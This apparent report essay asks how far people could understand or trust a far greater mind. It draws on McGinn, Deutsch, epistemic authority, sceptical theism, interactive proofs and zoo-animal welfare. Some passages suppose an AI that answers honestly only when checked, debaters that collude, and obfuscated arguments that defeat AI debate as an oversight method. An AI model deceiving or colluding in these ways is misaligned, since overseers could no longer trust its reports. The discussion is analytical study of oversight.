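A greater mind might also have concepts that we could never acquire. The philosopher Colin McGinn called this possibility "cognitive closure" in his 1989 paper *Can We Solve the Mind-Body Problem?*. A type of mind is closed to a property if it cannot form the concepts needed to grasp that property. A monkey may be able to grasp properties that a rat cannot, and we may be able to grasp some that a monkey cannot, such as the property of being an electron. McGinn stresses that closure does not make a property less real. Electrons exist even if monkeys cannot conceive of them, just as ultraviolet light existed before anyone could detect it.

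A mind unable to grasp an explanation could still notice that it was missing one. McGinn imagines a creature whose ideas are all copies of what it has seen, heard or felt. It could not form the idea of an atom, so it could never explain why solids melt, but it might well wonder why they do. He thinks humans are in a similar position with consciousness. He argues that some natural property of the brain must explain how it produces experience, but that neither introspection nor the study of the brain will ever reveal that property to us.

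A long failure to explain something is weak evidence that human minds can never explain it. McGinn himself calls our failure to explain consciousness so far "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive". He notes that John Locke thought in the seventeenth century that the true science of matter would always be beyond human beings, and that Locke now seems to have been wrong.

Vlerick and Boudry (2017), in *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure*, object that McGinn's reasons support only the weaker conclusion that a correct theory of consciousness might never feel to us like an explanation. We might still be able to state it. Physicists are in a similar position with quantum mechanics. They can write it down and use it to make extremely accurate predictions, but hardly any of them claim to be able to picture what it describes.

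A greater mind would make closure easier to test. If no human has ever had a concept, we cannot now tell whether humans are unable to form it or just haven't done so. A greater mind that had the concept could try to teach it to us, as researchers have done with chess grandmasters and some of the concepts used by the program AlphaZero. Success would show that humans can form the concept, but failure would be weaker evidence that they can't, because the teaching might have been bad.

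### Deutsch's universal explainers

David Deutsch, the physicist who denies that minds can differ in kind, thinks humans can understand anything. In *David Deutsch*, a conversation with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he started from the same idea as the LessWrong argument about Turing machines, that a brain lacks only speed and memory. He added that people can make up for both. If someone builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, he argued, we can use the same technology to speed up our own thinking.

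Deutsch gives a similar answer to the suggestion that a greater mind might have special hardware for some insight we lack. He argues that this hardware could affect the rest of the mind only by sending it signals or changing its chemistry, and that an artificial device that sent our brains the same signals would give us the same insight.

The astronomer Martin Rees suggested that some aspects of reality might be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee. A forum post, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, reprints Deutsch's answer from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If we lack only speed and memory, he writes, computers can help us, as pencil and paper always have. If we lack something else, part of the world is inexplicable, which he regards as "tantamount to an appeal to the supernatural".

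That last step is too quick, because something can be explicable to one mind and not to another. Eclipses are a mystery to every chimpanzee, but they are not supernatural. Deutsch would say that chimpanzees are a bad comparison, because they cannot create explanations at all. He told Patel that even a cat that works out how to open a door by jumping on the handle is running a very sophisticated program from its genes, whereas people who tell a story round a campfire are doing the same kind of thing as scientists. He thinks that any creature that can create explanations can in principle explain anything. Like Buchanan's view of moral status, Deutsch's view has a single threshold, which humans have already crossed, and no higher one. A reader of the forum post pointed out that this is hard to test, because if there were something that no human could think of, no human could offer it as a counterexample.

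Patel asked whether Deutsch's claim applied to everyone. He said that more than a fifth of American adults could not do basic tasks such as adding up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether they could explain quantum computing. Deutsch said that they could, unless they had brain damage, but that they might first have to learn a whole intellectual culture, including its logic and physics. He compared them to a man who would like to speak Mandarin and is able to learn it, but never will because he doesn't want it enough to do the work. Most people might likewise be able to understand a greater mind but never want to enough to do the work.

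### Thirty-two million years

Deutsch accepts that speed limits what we can do. He says some versions of the travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a list of cities, would take us longer than the age of the universe to solve. Even much shorter calculations are impractical by hand. The table compares a person who does one step a second, without sleeping, with a computer that does a billion steps a second.

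| Steps in the reasoning | Person | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| 10^6 | 12 days | a thousandth of a second |
| 10^9 | 32 years | 1 second |
| 10^12 | 32,000 years | 17 minutes |
| 10^15 | 32 million years | 12 days |

The person would also make mistakes. With one slip in every million steps, the longest calculation in the table would contain a billion errors.

Deutsch would give the person a computer. He likes Einstein's remark, "My pencil and I are more clever than I." But another reader of the forum post argued that the pencil worked for Einstein because everything important he wrote down went back into his head. A computer might return a one-line answer after 10^15 steps, and its user would know the answer without knowing why it was right. Recalling kindergarten, the reader added that a child of that age could have learned to manipulate the symbols of logic, but would have had no idea why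 anyone did it and could not have worked out the rules again after forgetting them.

If the steps did not depend on one another, people could divide the work. Eight billion people doing one step a second would finish 10^15 steps in about 35 hours. Each would have followed 125,000 steps, but none would understand the argument.

The remaining option is to speed up the person. Someone whose thoughts ran a billion times faster could follow the whole calculation in twelve days and perhaps understand it. Deutsch would count this as a human understanding the reasoning. In Edward's terms, the person would no longer be one of "us". If Nagel is right, she might find it as hard to explain the reasoning to her old friends as we would to explain tax law to a nine-year-old.

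Being able to follow an argument in principle is still useful, because each step can be understood and anyone who doubts a step can examine it. But this gives little protection against a single hidden mistake. If an argument had 10^15 steps and one were wrong, a person who checked a million steps at random would have a one-in-a-billion chance of finding it, unless the argument had been arranged so that a mistake showed up in many places. People could also have a separate machine check every step, but they would then be trusting that machine. Most importantly, a long argument may have a shorter version.

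### Shorter proofs and new words

Suppose someone wants to add up all the whole numbers from 1 to 10^15. Adding one number a second would take 32 million years. But the first and last numbers add up to 10^15 + 1, and so do the second and the second-last, and so on. There are 10^15/2 such pairs, so one multiplication gives the total. A ten-year-old can see why this works.

New words can shorten an explanation just as much. A grandparent is a parent of a parent. Suppose another word meant a grandparent of a grandparent, and each further word applied the one before it twice. After fifty such definitions, writing out the last word in full would take 2^50 uses of "parent", or more than 10^15. Reading the result aloud at one word a second would take about 36 million years, but a patient pupil could learn the fifty definitions in an afternoon.

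This greatly reduces what we would gain if Davidson were right that every truth can be translated into our language. A greater mind might be able to say everything in words we already have, but the translation might still be useless to us. We would do better to learn its words, if we could.

Some information cannot be shortened. There are 2^1000 strings of a thousand zeros and ones, but fewer than 2^990 strings with under 990 digits, so fewer than one in a thousand can have a description more than ten digits shorter than itself. Most strings can be conveyed only by more or less reading them out. A greater mind could remember many more of them than we can, but it would not know any deeper reason for them, because there is none. People would miss more where a subject had an explanation that was far shorter than the facts it explained but still too long for any human to take in.

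### Knowing what it is like

Nagel chose bats as his example in *What Is It Like to Be a Bat?* because they are mammals, so we can be sure they have experiences, but their senses are very different from ours. A zoologist can learn how a bat uses echoes to find a moth without learning what this is like for the bat. McGinn thinks people can form concepts only of the kinds of experience they have themselves, so someone born blind cannot grasp what it is like to see red.

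Humans fail to imagine a bat's experience because its body and senses are different from ours, not because it is cleverer. A greater mind with eyes, moods and a body like ours might be easier to imagine from the inside than a bat is, while one that felt nothing would have no experience to imagine. A greater mind might also fail to imagine human experience. If it had never been in pain, it might know every fact about the human nervous system and still not know what toothache is like.

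Understanding what a greater mind's life is like would matter most for moral questions. People would not need that understanding to judge whether the mind's advice about bridges was sound. But Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries have strong claims on resources because their pleasures are so intense. If one of them asked for half the world's electricity on these grounds, people would have no similar experience to compare with what it described.

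### What each kind would take

How much people could understand would depend on their own efforts, on the greater mind and on the subject.

| | People would need | The greater mind would need | The subject would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting what it brings about | To know its aims and its record | Stable aims that it does not hide | Results that depend more on skill than on luck |
| Following its reasons | Training, patience and a good memory | To look for shorter proofs and explain them | An argument that can be made short enough |
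| Sharing its concepts | Brains able to form them, and perhaps years of study | To invent words and examples and teach them in a sensible order | Some connection with what people already know |
| Knowing what it is like to be it | Similar senses and feelings, or altered brains | To have experiences at all | Experiences that resemble human ones |

The greater mind's willingness to teach might matter as much as people's ability to understand. It might find a result in a second but need far longer to explain it in a way people could follow, and it might have no reason to bother. It might also oversimplify. Schoolteachers tell children that electrons circle the nucleus like planets, which is easy to remember but wrong, and the children discover the error only if they go on to study physics. People taught by a greater mind might never learn enough to discover such errors.

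Even a correct explanation might not give the greater mind's own reasons. Mathematicians often guess a theorem is true long before they can prove it, and the proof they publish may have little to do with what made them guess it. Someone who followed a greater mind's proof would still know the theorem was true, but someone who followed its argument for a new law could see that the case was good without knowing whether the mind had proposed the law for that reason or for one it preferred not to mention.

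Some of a greater mind's conclusions would probably have no explanation short enough for any human to follow, even if the mind were willing to teach. People would then have to decide whether to believe those conclusions without understanding why they were true.

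## When should one believe a mind whose reasons one cannot follow?

Most people believe that the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, but few could say how anyone found out. They rely on geologists, whose reasons they could follow if they studied long enough. They might never be able to follow a greater mind's reasons, however long they studied. Philosophers call a source an epistemic authority for someone when it is so much better placed to judge than that person that its belief gives them a reason to believe the same. Philosophers disagree about what the person should then do with the reasons they already had.

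### Replacing one's own reasons

The American philosopher Linda Zagzebski holds, in her 2012 book *Epistemic Authority*, that an authority's belief should replace a person's own reasons on a matter, not join them as one more reason. Philosophers call this preemption. Baril's review of the book, also titled *Epistemic Authority*, explains that the reason to believe an authority does not depend on what it believes. If the authority had believed the opposite, the person would have had reason to believe the opposite too. People are justified in treating a source as an authority if they carefully judge that they will do better by relying on it than by working things out themselves, a standard that even a thermometer can meet.

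One argument for preemption appeals to track records. Suppose a doctor can tell whether a mole is dangerous in 95 cases out of 100, while her patient can tell in 60. If he always accepts her verdict, he will be right 95 times. If he overrules her in ten cases, and she is right in nine of them, he will be right only 87 times. Overruling her helps only if he can pick out cases where she is more likely to be wrong than right.

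In *Preemptive Authority*, Grundmann offers an argument he considers better. A pupil called Sara learns that, according to Einstein, there is not always a fact about whether two events are simultaneous. Her everyday experience suggests otherwise. But Einstein had already taken such experience into account, so if Sara weighs hers against his verdict, she counts the same evidence twice. Grundmann compares her to someone who sees objects that look red and then learns that a red lamp is shining on them. Once she knows about the lamp, their red appearance is no evidence of their colour, however vivid it is.

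Grundmann states the limits of this argument. An expert's verdict replaces only the evidence that she has presumably considered, only within her own field, and only where the evidence supports a single answer. A patient who forgot to mention an allergy still has a reason that his doctor's verdict does not replace. People would also know some things that a greater mind might not, such as whether their teeth hurt.

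Preemption looks odd when a person already agrees with the expert. A student who has proved a theorem and then hears that a great mathematician believes it would apparently have to replace her proof with the mathematician's word. Jäger's *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2016) raises this kind of objection. Grundmann replies that the expert's word is still the safer basis for belief, because the student may have got the right answer by luck. She can keep studying the reasons to understand them, and once she regularly reaches the expert's answers by herself, she has become an expert too. If the expert is a greater mind, people might never reach that stage.

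### Four thousand pills an hour

Zagzebski imagines a doctor who tells a patient to take 4,000 pills an hour for the rest of his life. She thinks the patient may conclude that the doctor is not an authority. The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that someone who has given up all his own reasons has no basis left for that conclusion. Grundmann agrees that the patient can't reject the advice simply for sounding absurd, because it sounds absurd to him on the basis of his own medical opinions, which no longer count.

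But the patient still has reasons from outside medicine to doubt the doctor. If doctors prescribed that many pills, he would have heard of it, so this doctor probably disagrees with her colleagues. Similarly, someone who hears a forecaster predict a rain of potatoes can object on the basis of physics. Grundmann accepts that in an isolated community with no news of other doctors, the patient might have no such reasons, and that it could then be rational to believe the doctor. He adds that a single opinion might not be enough when a life is at stake, although this would be just as true of unsurprising advice.

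Grundmann also points out that many truths sound absurd to people who don't know the subject. Suppose a rope fits tightly round the equator and someone makes it 12 metres longer. Most people expect the gap between the rope and the ground to be almost nothing, but it would be 1.9 metres on average. (The circumference of a circle is 2π times its radius, so adding 12 metres to the first adds 12/2π metres to the second.)

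A greater mind would leave people with far fewer grounds for objection. The patient can appeal to physics or logic because his doctor is no expert in them, but a greater mind would know those subjects better than we do too. The agreement of human experts wouldn't count for much against it either. On Grundmann's view, the greater mind's judgment would replace most of our own reasons on most subjects, and humanity would be like the isolated community.

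But that conclusion is about what the greater mind believes, and people would hear only what it chose to tell them. If it gave outrageous advice, this would be weak evidence that it was mistaken but might be much stronger evidence that it was lying. Zagzebski argues that we can assume other people are sincere because they are basically like us. We naturally tell the truth unless we have some special reason not to, so presumably they do too. Nobody could assume that a machine or a visitor from another planet is like us in this way.

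Lackey's *Preemption and the Problem of the Predatory Expert* names a related danger. An expert out to exploit people would want them to set their own reasons aside, since those reasons might be the only thing that could expose him.

### How a layman could recognise an authority

People need evidence to identify an authority, but preemption then requires them to stop using their own evidence. *Expert Authority and Its Assessment* (2025) discusses this tension. The two requirements are compatible because evidence about a source differs from evidence about the question one asks it. For example, someone who knows nothing about meteorology can still count how often a forecaster was right.

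In a 2001 paper, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that laymen can use to choose between experts: how well each expert argues, how many other experts agree, what credentials each has, whether either has something to gain, and how often each has been right before. A greater mind would probably win an argument with a human whether or not it was right, and no human could test it well enough to give it credentials. Agreement among greater minds would help only if they had reached their conclusions independently, so ten copies of one mind would be no better evidence than one copy.

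The mind's track record would be more useful. Grundmann notes that an astronomer can predict a comet's return far better than a layman, but is no better at seeing whether it has returned. People could likewise check many of a greater mind's predictions without knowing how it made them.

A record of correct answers proves less than it seems to. A mind that was wrong 3 per cent of the time would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of answering 100 questions in a row correctly. Success on one kind of question is also weak evidence about other kinds. Above all, the record is better evidence of ability than of honesty, because a deceitful mind could answer truthfully whenever people were able to check and lie otherwise. People could reduce this danger by including questions whose answers they already knew, as long as the mind couldn't tell which ones these were.

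People might also get different answers from two greater minds. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (Bell, 2026) reports that the philosopher Rico Hauswald calls the choice between rival AI systems the "subject/2-AI" problem. *Expert Authority and Objectivity* (Watson, 2025) argues that the public is not equipped to settle even disagreements between human experts. But people would at least learn from the disagreement that one of the minds was wrong or lying.

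### Experts, authorities and instruments

Philosophers have begun to ask whether existing AI systems can be epistemic authorities. The usual definition seems to exclude them, since it requires an authority to have beliefs and to share information through testimony, which most accounts say involves an intention to communicate. Hauswald (2025) proposes changing the definition. *No Epistemic Respect for Bullshit Machines or LLMs* (Mizrahi, 2025) quotes him as saying that deferring to a language model means treating its outputs as signs of the truth that are strong enough to justify believing what they suggest. Mizrahi objects that such systems may produce text without regard for truth, and that nobody can hold them responsible for it.

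In *Experts or Authorities?* (2024), Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue that an AI system cannot have genuine expertise, however accurate it is. They draw on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge by the intellectual qualities of the knower. According to *New Publication*, a notice from the Zurich bioethics institute IBME, they allow such systems only weak authority in certain contexts.

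Someone deciding what to believe may not need to settle this. A sailor would be foolish to ignore a barometer, even though it is neither an expert nor a witness. The distinction matters more for honesty, because a greater mind with beliefs and aims of its own might have a reason to mislead people, which a barometer does not. The more a machine resembled a human expert, the more people would need to know about its motives as well as its accuracy.

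Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, thinks that preemption is especially risky with AI. He writes that AI systems do not hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might, and that users may assume a system with an excellent record has already considered everything they know. A doctor who stops using her own judgement may also lose it. Lange therefore treats a system's output as a reason to be combined with the user's own reasons. Users should defer to a reliable system unless at least one of these conditions holds:

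- The question lies outside the field in which people have validated the system.
- There is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same mistakes.
- A comparably reliable human or machine disagrees.
- The user has a reason that the system has plausibly not considered.

In practice, Lange's view is close to Grundmann's, which has similar exceptions. The main difference is that Lange's users keep thinking about the question, so they are more likely to notice when an exception applies. His first condition would be very restrictive with a greater mind. People could validate such a mind only on questions they had some way of checking, and these might not include the ones they most wanted help with.

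### Reasons that only God could see

Believers and atheists have argued for centuries about whether to trust a mind whose reasons nobody can see. Luck used the comparison with God to ask about freedom, but it also applies to belief. In 1979, the philosopher William Rowe described a fawn that is badly burned in a forest fire and lies in agony for several days before it dies. He could think of no good that an all-powerful being could achieve only by allowing this suffering. He inferred that there is probably no such good, and therefore probably no all-powerful and perfectly good God.

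Stephen Wykstra replied to Rowe in 1984 that someone who sees no reason for an evil may conclude that there appears to be none only if they would probably have noticed a reason had there been one. Someone who looks into a garage and sees no car can conclude that there is no car, but they cannot rule out a flea just because they don't see one. Wykstra thought that we are about as likely to grasp God's purposes as a one-month-old baby is to grasp why its parents let it suffer pain. If so, our failure to see a reason for the fawn's suffering is no evidence that there is none. This position came to be called sceptical theism, because it combines belief in God with scepticism about our ability to know his reasons.

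Rowe answered that when a child suffers for reasons it cannot understand, loving parents try to comfort the child by staying at the bedside and letting the child know they care. Many people who suffer terribly have no sense that God is with them, so Rowe thought the comparison with parents counted against Wykstra.

Another objection is that sceptical theism would disable ordinary moral judgement. Michael Almeida and Graham Oppy argued in 2003 that if the fawn's suffering may serve some good beyond our understanding, so may any suffering that we could prevent. Someone who saw a child drowning could then never say that a rescue would be best overall. Michael Bergmann and Michael Rea replied that we can still act on the goods and evils we know about. That seems right as far as it goes. A bystander must decide on the evidence she has, and the possibility that the drowning serves some hidden purpose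 is offset by the possibility that a rescue does.

This answer protects our judgements about what we should do, but not about what God does. If hidden reasons can justify the fawn's death, it is hard to name an event that they couldn't justify and that could therefore count against God's goodness. Erik Wielenberg argued in 2010 that if God may have unknown reasons for allowing terrible suffering, he may also have unknown reasons for lying to us, so sceptical theists can't be sure that what God tells them is true.

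### What carries over to a finite mind

Wykstra's condition applies to any mind far greater than ours. If such a mind ordered a town's only hospital to close, nobody's being able to think of a good reason would not show that it had none. A finite mind is easier to excuse than God in one respect, because an all-powerful being could presumably get what it wanted without hurting anyone, while a finite one might have to cause harm to prevent something worse, as a surgeon does.

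Many believers take God to be good by definition, or think they have independent proof of God's goodness. But people would have to infer a greater mind's goodness largely from what it did, so harm without a visible reason could count against its goodness, even if a good mind would sometimes cause such harm.

Suppose people are 90 per cent sure that the mind is good, and that a good mind would order something that looks as harmful as closing a hospital in 1 per cent of its decisions, and a bad mind in 20 per cent. A bad mind is twenty times as likely to give such an order, so when the mind gives one, the odds that it is good fall from 9:1 to 9:20, and people should now be only about 31 per cent sure that it is good. Someone who started out completely certain that the mind was good would stay certain no matter how many such orders it gave.

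The numbers are invented, but the calculation shows where the appeal to hidden reasons goes too far. Hidden reasons could explain why a good mind might give a disturbing order, but a bad mind might give the same order more often. Unless people are already certain that the mind is good, they still have to ask whether the order is more likely to come from a good mind or a bad one.

Wielenberg's problem applies fully here, since a kind mind might think that people were better off not knowing something. Rowe's point about the parents also applies, because a greater mind could usually say something about its reasons, or at least show that it knew what it was asking people to bear. If it could easily do this and never did, people would have another reason to be suspicious. A finite mind, unlike God, might also have made a mistake.

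Finally, someone might accept that the mind had a good reason for closing the hospital and still refuse to help close it. People who carry out an order have to answer for it based on what they knew, and "it may have had its reasons" would excuse any order.

### Taking a moral conclusion on trust

Suppose a greater mind told people that something they did every day was seriously wrong, but that they could never understand why. Many who would accept its advice on building a bridge would hesitate to believe this.

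In a 2009 paper, Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral questions. Instead of thinking them through, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Hills accepts that Eleanor may know that it is wrong. But Eleanor does not understand why, so she could not explain it in her own words or work out what to think about a new case, such as oysters. Hills argues that a good person does the right thing for the reasons that make it right, whereas Eleanor refuses a steak because her friend said that eating meat is wrong.

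Sarah McGrath, also writing in 2009, asked why this kind of deference seems strange when nobody minds relying on others for the distance to the Moon. Her subject was pure moral deference, which means accepting someone's moral verdict without learning any new non-moral fact from them. If people stopped eating oysters because a greater mind discovered that oysters feel pain, their deference would not be pure, because they would be relying on it for a fact of biology and could still understand why eating oysters was wrong. In later work, McGrath pointed out that we have no independent way to check who is good at moral judgement. We can check a forecaster's predictions against what happens, but we can test someone's moral verdicts only against our own moral opinions.

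In one of Grundmann's cases, a trusted pastor tells his isolated community that women are morally inferior to men. Grundmann concedes that if the members know of no other moral experts who disagree, they should believe him. This is harder to accept than believing the doctor with the pills. McGrath's point offers a way to avoid that conclusion. The doctor could have earned her authority by curing people, but the community may never have had good evidence that the pastor was a moral expert. If it didn't, his word did not replace the members' own reasons. Similarly, a greater mind's success in physics would not make it a moral expert.

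Baril raises a different doubt about deferring on moral and religious matters. She suggests that reaching such beliefs through one's own understanding is an important part of living well, so for some people it may be more rational to work them out than to take them on authority.

But if the greater mind is right, people who refuse to change until they understand why will go on doing wrong, and others will suffer for it. Someone who is being mistreated cares little whether the mistreatment stops for the best reason. If there were good evidence that the mind's moral judgement was sound, people should stop first and look for the reasons afterwards. Their lack of understanding would still be a loss, but Hills's argument gives them a reason to remedy it, not to carry on as before.

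How much evidence people should require depends on what they would have to do. Eleanor misses some good dinners if her friend is wrong, but people who killed someone because a greater mind told them to would have committed murder if it was wrong. They might reasonably give something up on its word alone, but they should require far more evidence before doing something terrible.

### When checking is easier than finding

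People can sometimes check a mind's answer without following its reasons or taking its word. In 1903, the American mathematician Frank Nelson Cole showed an audience that 2^67 − 1 is the product of 193,707,721 and 761,838,257,287. He reportedly said that finding the two numbers had taken him three years of Sundays. Anyone who can do long multiplication can check the result in a few minutes, without trusting Cole or knowing how he found the numbers.

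Computers have extended this kind of checking to very long proofs. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof about the equations that describe moving fluids. Gamburd (2026) writes in *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* that the text came with 616,000 lines of Lean, a language in which a program can verify every step, and that at the time of writing nobody had publicly claimed to have read the whole proof. Someone can accept such a proof without trusting the system that produced it, but they need to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement means what they think it means. Gamburd does not object to this kind of verification but complains that it shows only that a theorem is true, not why.

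Some claims seem to have no short proof that anyone could check in this way, but a weak checker may still be able to test them by asking questions. Computer scientists call such an exchange an interactive proof. A well-known example, published by Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson in 1986, concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs count as the same if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. To prove that they are the same, one only has to show the right relabelling. Proving that they differ is harder, because one has to rule out every relabelling, and thirty points allow more than 10^32 of them. (There are shortcuts for most graphs, but nobody has found a method that is proven to be fast for all.)

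Suppose a greater mind claims that two graphs differ. The checker can test the claim like this:

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose one of the two graphs.
2. She relabels its points at random and shows the result to the greater mind.
3. The greater mind has to say which graph she started with.

If the graphs differ, a sufficiently able mind can give the right answer every time. If they are the same, the relabelled graph could equally well have come from either, so any mind, however able, can only guess. A false claim that the graphs differ therefore has a one-in-two chance of surviving one round, a one-in-four chance of surviving two, and a 1 in 1,048,576 (2^20) chance of surviving twenty.

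The checker does not need to assume that the greater mind is honest or be nearly as clever as it is. After twenty correct answers, she would have excellent evidence that the graphs were different, without knowing where they differed. But she has to keep her coin flips secret. If she chose the graphs in her head instead, a greater mind might learn to predict her choices and pass the test with a false claim.

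### From graphs to debates

In 1990, Adi Shamir, building on work by several others, proved that interactive proofs can do far more than compare graphs. His theorem, usually written IP = PSPACE, states that two sets of problems are the same. IP is the set of problems on which a fast checker, by tossing coins and asking questions, can test the claims of a prover with unlimited computing power. PSPACE is the set of problems that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took.

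A prover might claim to a human checker that the first player can force a win from a given position in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two sides of the board. Following every line of play might take longer than the age of the universe. But the prover can turn its claim into one about an enormous sum, which the checker's random questions reduce, stage by stage, to a small calculation she can do herself. If the original claim was false, the prover almost always has to tell another lie at each stage to protect the previous one, until the checker's own calculation exposes it.

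The prover has to be able to answer all her questions, though. A real greater mind might know that a claim is true but lack the computing power to prove it this way.

A debate between two greater minds would replace the secret coin with an opponent. Suppose one of them claims that a calculation of 10^15 steps ends in the number 7, and the other denies it. The first states what the computer's memory contained halfway through, and the second says which half contains the mistake. They keep dividing the disputed part in the same way. Because 2^50 is more than 10^15, fifty divisions leave a single step, which a human judge can check. Following every step herself would take her 32 million years at one step per second.

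Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise powerful AI systems by having them debate each other. They showed that if both debaters play perfectly, a judge who can make only fast calculations can get the right answer to any problem in PSPACE. The idea depends on the debaters being able to expose each other's mistakes and wanting to do so. If they secretly agreed to support each other, the judge would learn nothing from the debate.

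It also depends on someone being able to find the mistake. In 2020, Beth Barnes and Christiano described obfuscated arguments, in which a dishonest debater breaks a false claim into many plausible steps. At least one step must be wrong, but neither debater can tell which. In the calculation above, the honest debater can rerun the program and find the first wrong step. In an ordinary argument, it might only be able to insist that there was a mistake somewhere, which a dishonest debater could also say about a sound argument. Experiments are needed to find out whether human judges would decide well in such debates.

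### Claims with no final step to check

These methods require a claim with an exact meaning, such as that no relabelling of one graph will turn it into another. Most of what people would want to ask a greater mind does not have this form. Whether a treaty will keep the peace, for example, depends on what many people will do over many years. Questioning the mind cannot replace evidence about the world, and most of that evidence would arrive only after people had to decide.

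Moral claims raise a further difficulty. Two greater minds debating whether to move a town out of a valley that often floods might agree on how high the water will rise and how many people it will drown, but disagree about whether saving those lives is worth breaking up a community that has lived there for six hundred years. The judge cannot settle this the way she checked a step of a calculation. She has to use her own moral judgement, which may be mistaken and which a skilled speaker can influence.

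Checking would still be useful in such a debate. The minds could show the judge that a forecast of the flood followed from the measurements, that a budget added up, or that a speaker had contradicted itself. Engineers could repeat the measurements. The people of the valley would know much better what they could lose by staying or leaving, even if they had to decide for themselves which loss was worse.

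## What do animals in zoos, homes and farms show?

No one has observed people living under a greater mind, but humans hold a similar position over billions of animals. They decide where the animals sleep, what they eat, whether they breed and often when they die. Minsky thought people would be lucky if machines kept them as pets, and Sparrow expects that people kept this way would be anxious to please even kind owners. How well captive animals do depends heavily on the species and on what researchers measure.

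### Why polar bears pace

Many captive animals develop stereotypies, which are repetitive movements with no apparent function. A bear may pace the same few metres for hours. Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Stereotyped behaviors*, describe how sows in cramped or bare housing bite the bars or chew with nothing in their mouths. Animal scientists generally regard stereotypies as a sign of poor welfare.

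In 2003, the zoologists Ros Clubb and Georgia Mason asked why some carnivores pace a lot in zoos and others hardly at all. They found that the best predictor was how widely a species roams in the wild, though many people had believed that pacing came from a frustrated urge to hunt. The species with the largest ranges paced the most and lost the most infants. Clubb and Mason noted that a typical polar bear enclosure was about a millionth the size of a wild polar bear's smallest range. *Can Zoos Ever Be Big Enough for Large Wild Animals?* cites their estimate that captive tigers spent 16.4 per cent of observed time pacing and lost 32 per cent of their infants.

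Bandeli, Mellor and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison with newer records in *The welfare problems of wide-ranging Carnivora reflect naturally itinerant lifestyles*. Their data covered pacing by 456 animals of 27 species and first-year deaths among 13,518 animals born in zoos. Species with large ranges still paced more, but their young were no longer more likely to die in the first year.

A better predictor of both problems was how nomadic a species was. The researchers measured this by comparing the distance an animal travels in a day with the distance around the edge of its yearly range. A red fox travels farther in a day than the distance around its range. A polar bear travels only a small fraction of the distance around its own range, and it moves to a different part of that range several times a year. Nomadic species paced more and lost more young. Polar bears that paced did so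 in about half of all observations, and more than half of the polar bear cubs born in zoos died before their first birthday. Red fox cubs survived better in zoos than in the wild.

The distance a species walks each day in the wild did not predict pacing, so lack of exercise is probably not the main cause. Bandeli and colleagues suggest that nomadic animals may miss making decisions, such as when to leave a place and where to settle next. They might also miss novelty or mental challenge. Nobody had yet compared remedies for these possible causes. If the lack of decisions is the main problem, a keeper could provide good food, safety and plenty of room and still not give the animal what it most needs.

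Pacing is an imperfect measure of how an animal feels. *Using the Welfare Quality® framework to develop a welfare assessment protocol*, a paper on chimpanzees, points out that a stereotypy such as pacing can become a habit that outlasts the conditions that caused it. A pacing animal may therefore have been miserable years ago but be fairly content now.

### Long lives and good lives

Most mammals live longer in zoos than in the wild. *Comparative analyses of longevity and senescence reveal variable survival benefits* (Tidière, Gaillard and colleagues, 2016) compared zoo and wild populations of 59 species. It measured longevity as the age by which 90 per cent of the animals that reached their first birthday had died. By this measure, 84 per cent of the species lived longer in zoos, including every carnivore.

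Species that breed fast and die young in the wild gained the most, because zoos protect them from predators, hunger and disease. Species that grow up slowly and live long gained less, and some gained nothing. Humans also grow up slowly and live long, and have already escaped most predators and famines, so they would gain little from such protection, although they might gain a lot from a greater mind's medicine.

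Elephants seemed to be the major exception. *Compromised Survivorship in Zoo Elephants* (Clubb, Rowcliffe and colleagues, 2008) compared 786 female elephants in European zoos with elephants in a Kenyan national park and in the Burmese timber industry.

| Female elephants | Median lifespan in zoos | Median lifespan in the comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| African, born in zoos | 16.9 years | 56.0 years in the park, or 35.9 counting deaths caused by people |
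| Asian, born in captivity | 18.9 years | 41.7 years in the timber industry |

The timber elephants were captives too, and they had to work. *Taming age mortality in semi-captive Asian elephants* (Crawley, Lahdenperä and colleagues, 2020) found that the risk of dying among timber elephants' calves rose by more than half at age four, when handlers tame them. Timber elephants still lived much longer than zoo elephants. Among Asian elephants in zoos, those born there died younger as adults than those captured in the wild, and moving an elephant to another zoo reduced its chances of survival for the next four years. Clubb and colleagues suspected that stress, obesity or both shortened zoo elephants' lives.

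Zoos have since improved. ZSL (2026), the society that runs London Zoo, announced a study of more than 3,000 zoo elephants that compared 1960 to 1992 with 1992 to 2024. Life expectancy had risen by up to 21 per cent for females and 44 per cent for males, and now matched or exceeded that of the Kenyan and Burmese elephants. In *ZIMS in Research*, Species360, which holds the records, gives larger habitats, softer floors, better veterinary care and more natural social groups as likely reasons.

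The campaign group Born Free, which wants British zoos to stop keeping elephants, was not persuaded by the study. In its response, *Can an elephant ever really thrive in a zoo?*, Lewis objects that the figures for wild elephants include those killed by people, which makes zoos look better. He adds that in most groups fewer zoo-born calves than wild or timber calves reached their first birthday, and that a third of elephants in British zoos showed stereotypies, according to a 2021 report. Both sides have an interest in the result. The new study is better evidence than the old one about how long zoo elephants live now, but it doesn't answer Lewis's question about how well they live. The study also says that survival alone is not enough to judge welfare.

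Polar bears show most clearly that an animal can have a long life without having a good one. According to *Survival improvements of marine mammals in zoological institutions*, they have consistently survived better in zoos than in the wild, yet they are among the animals that pace the most.

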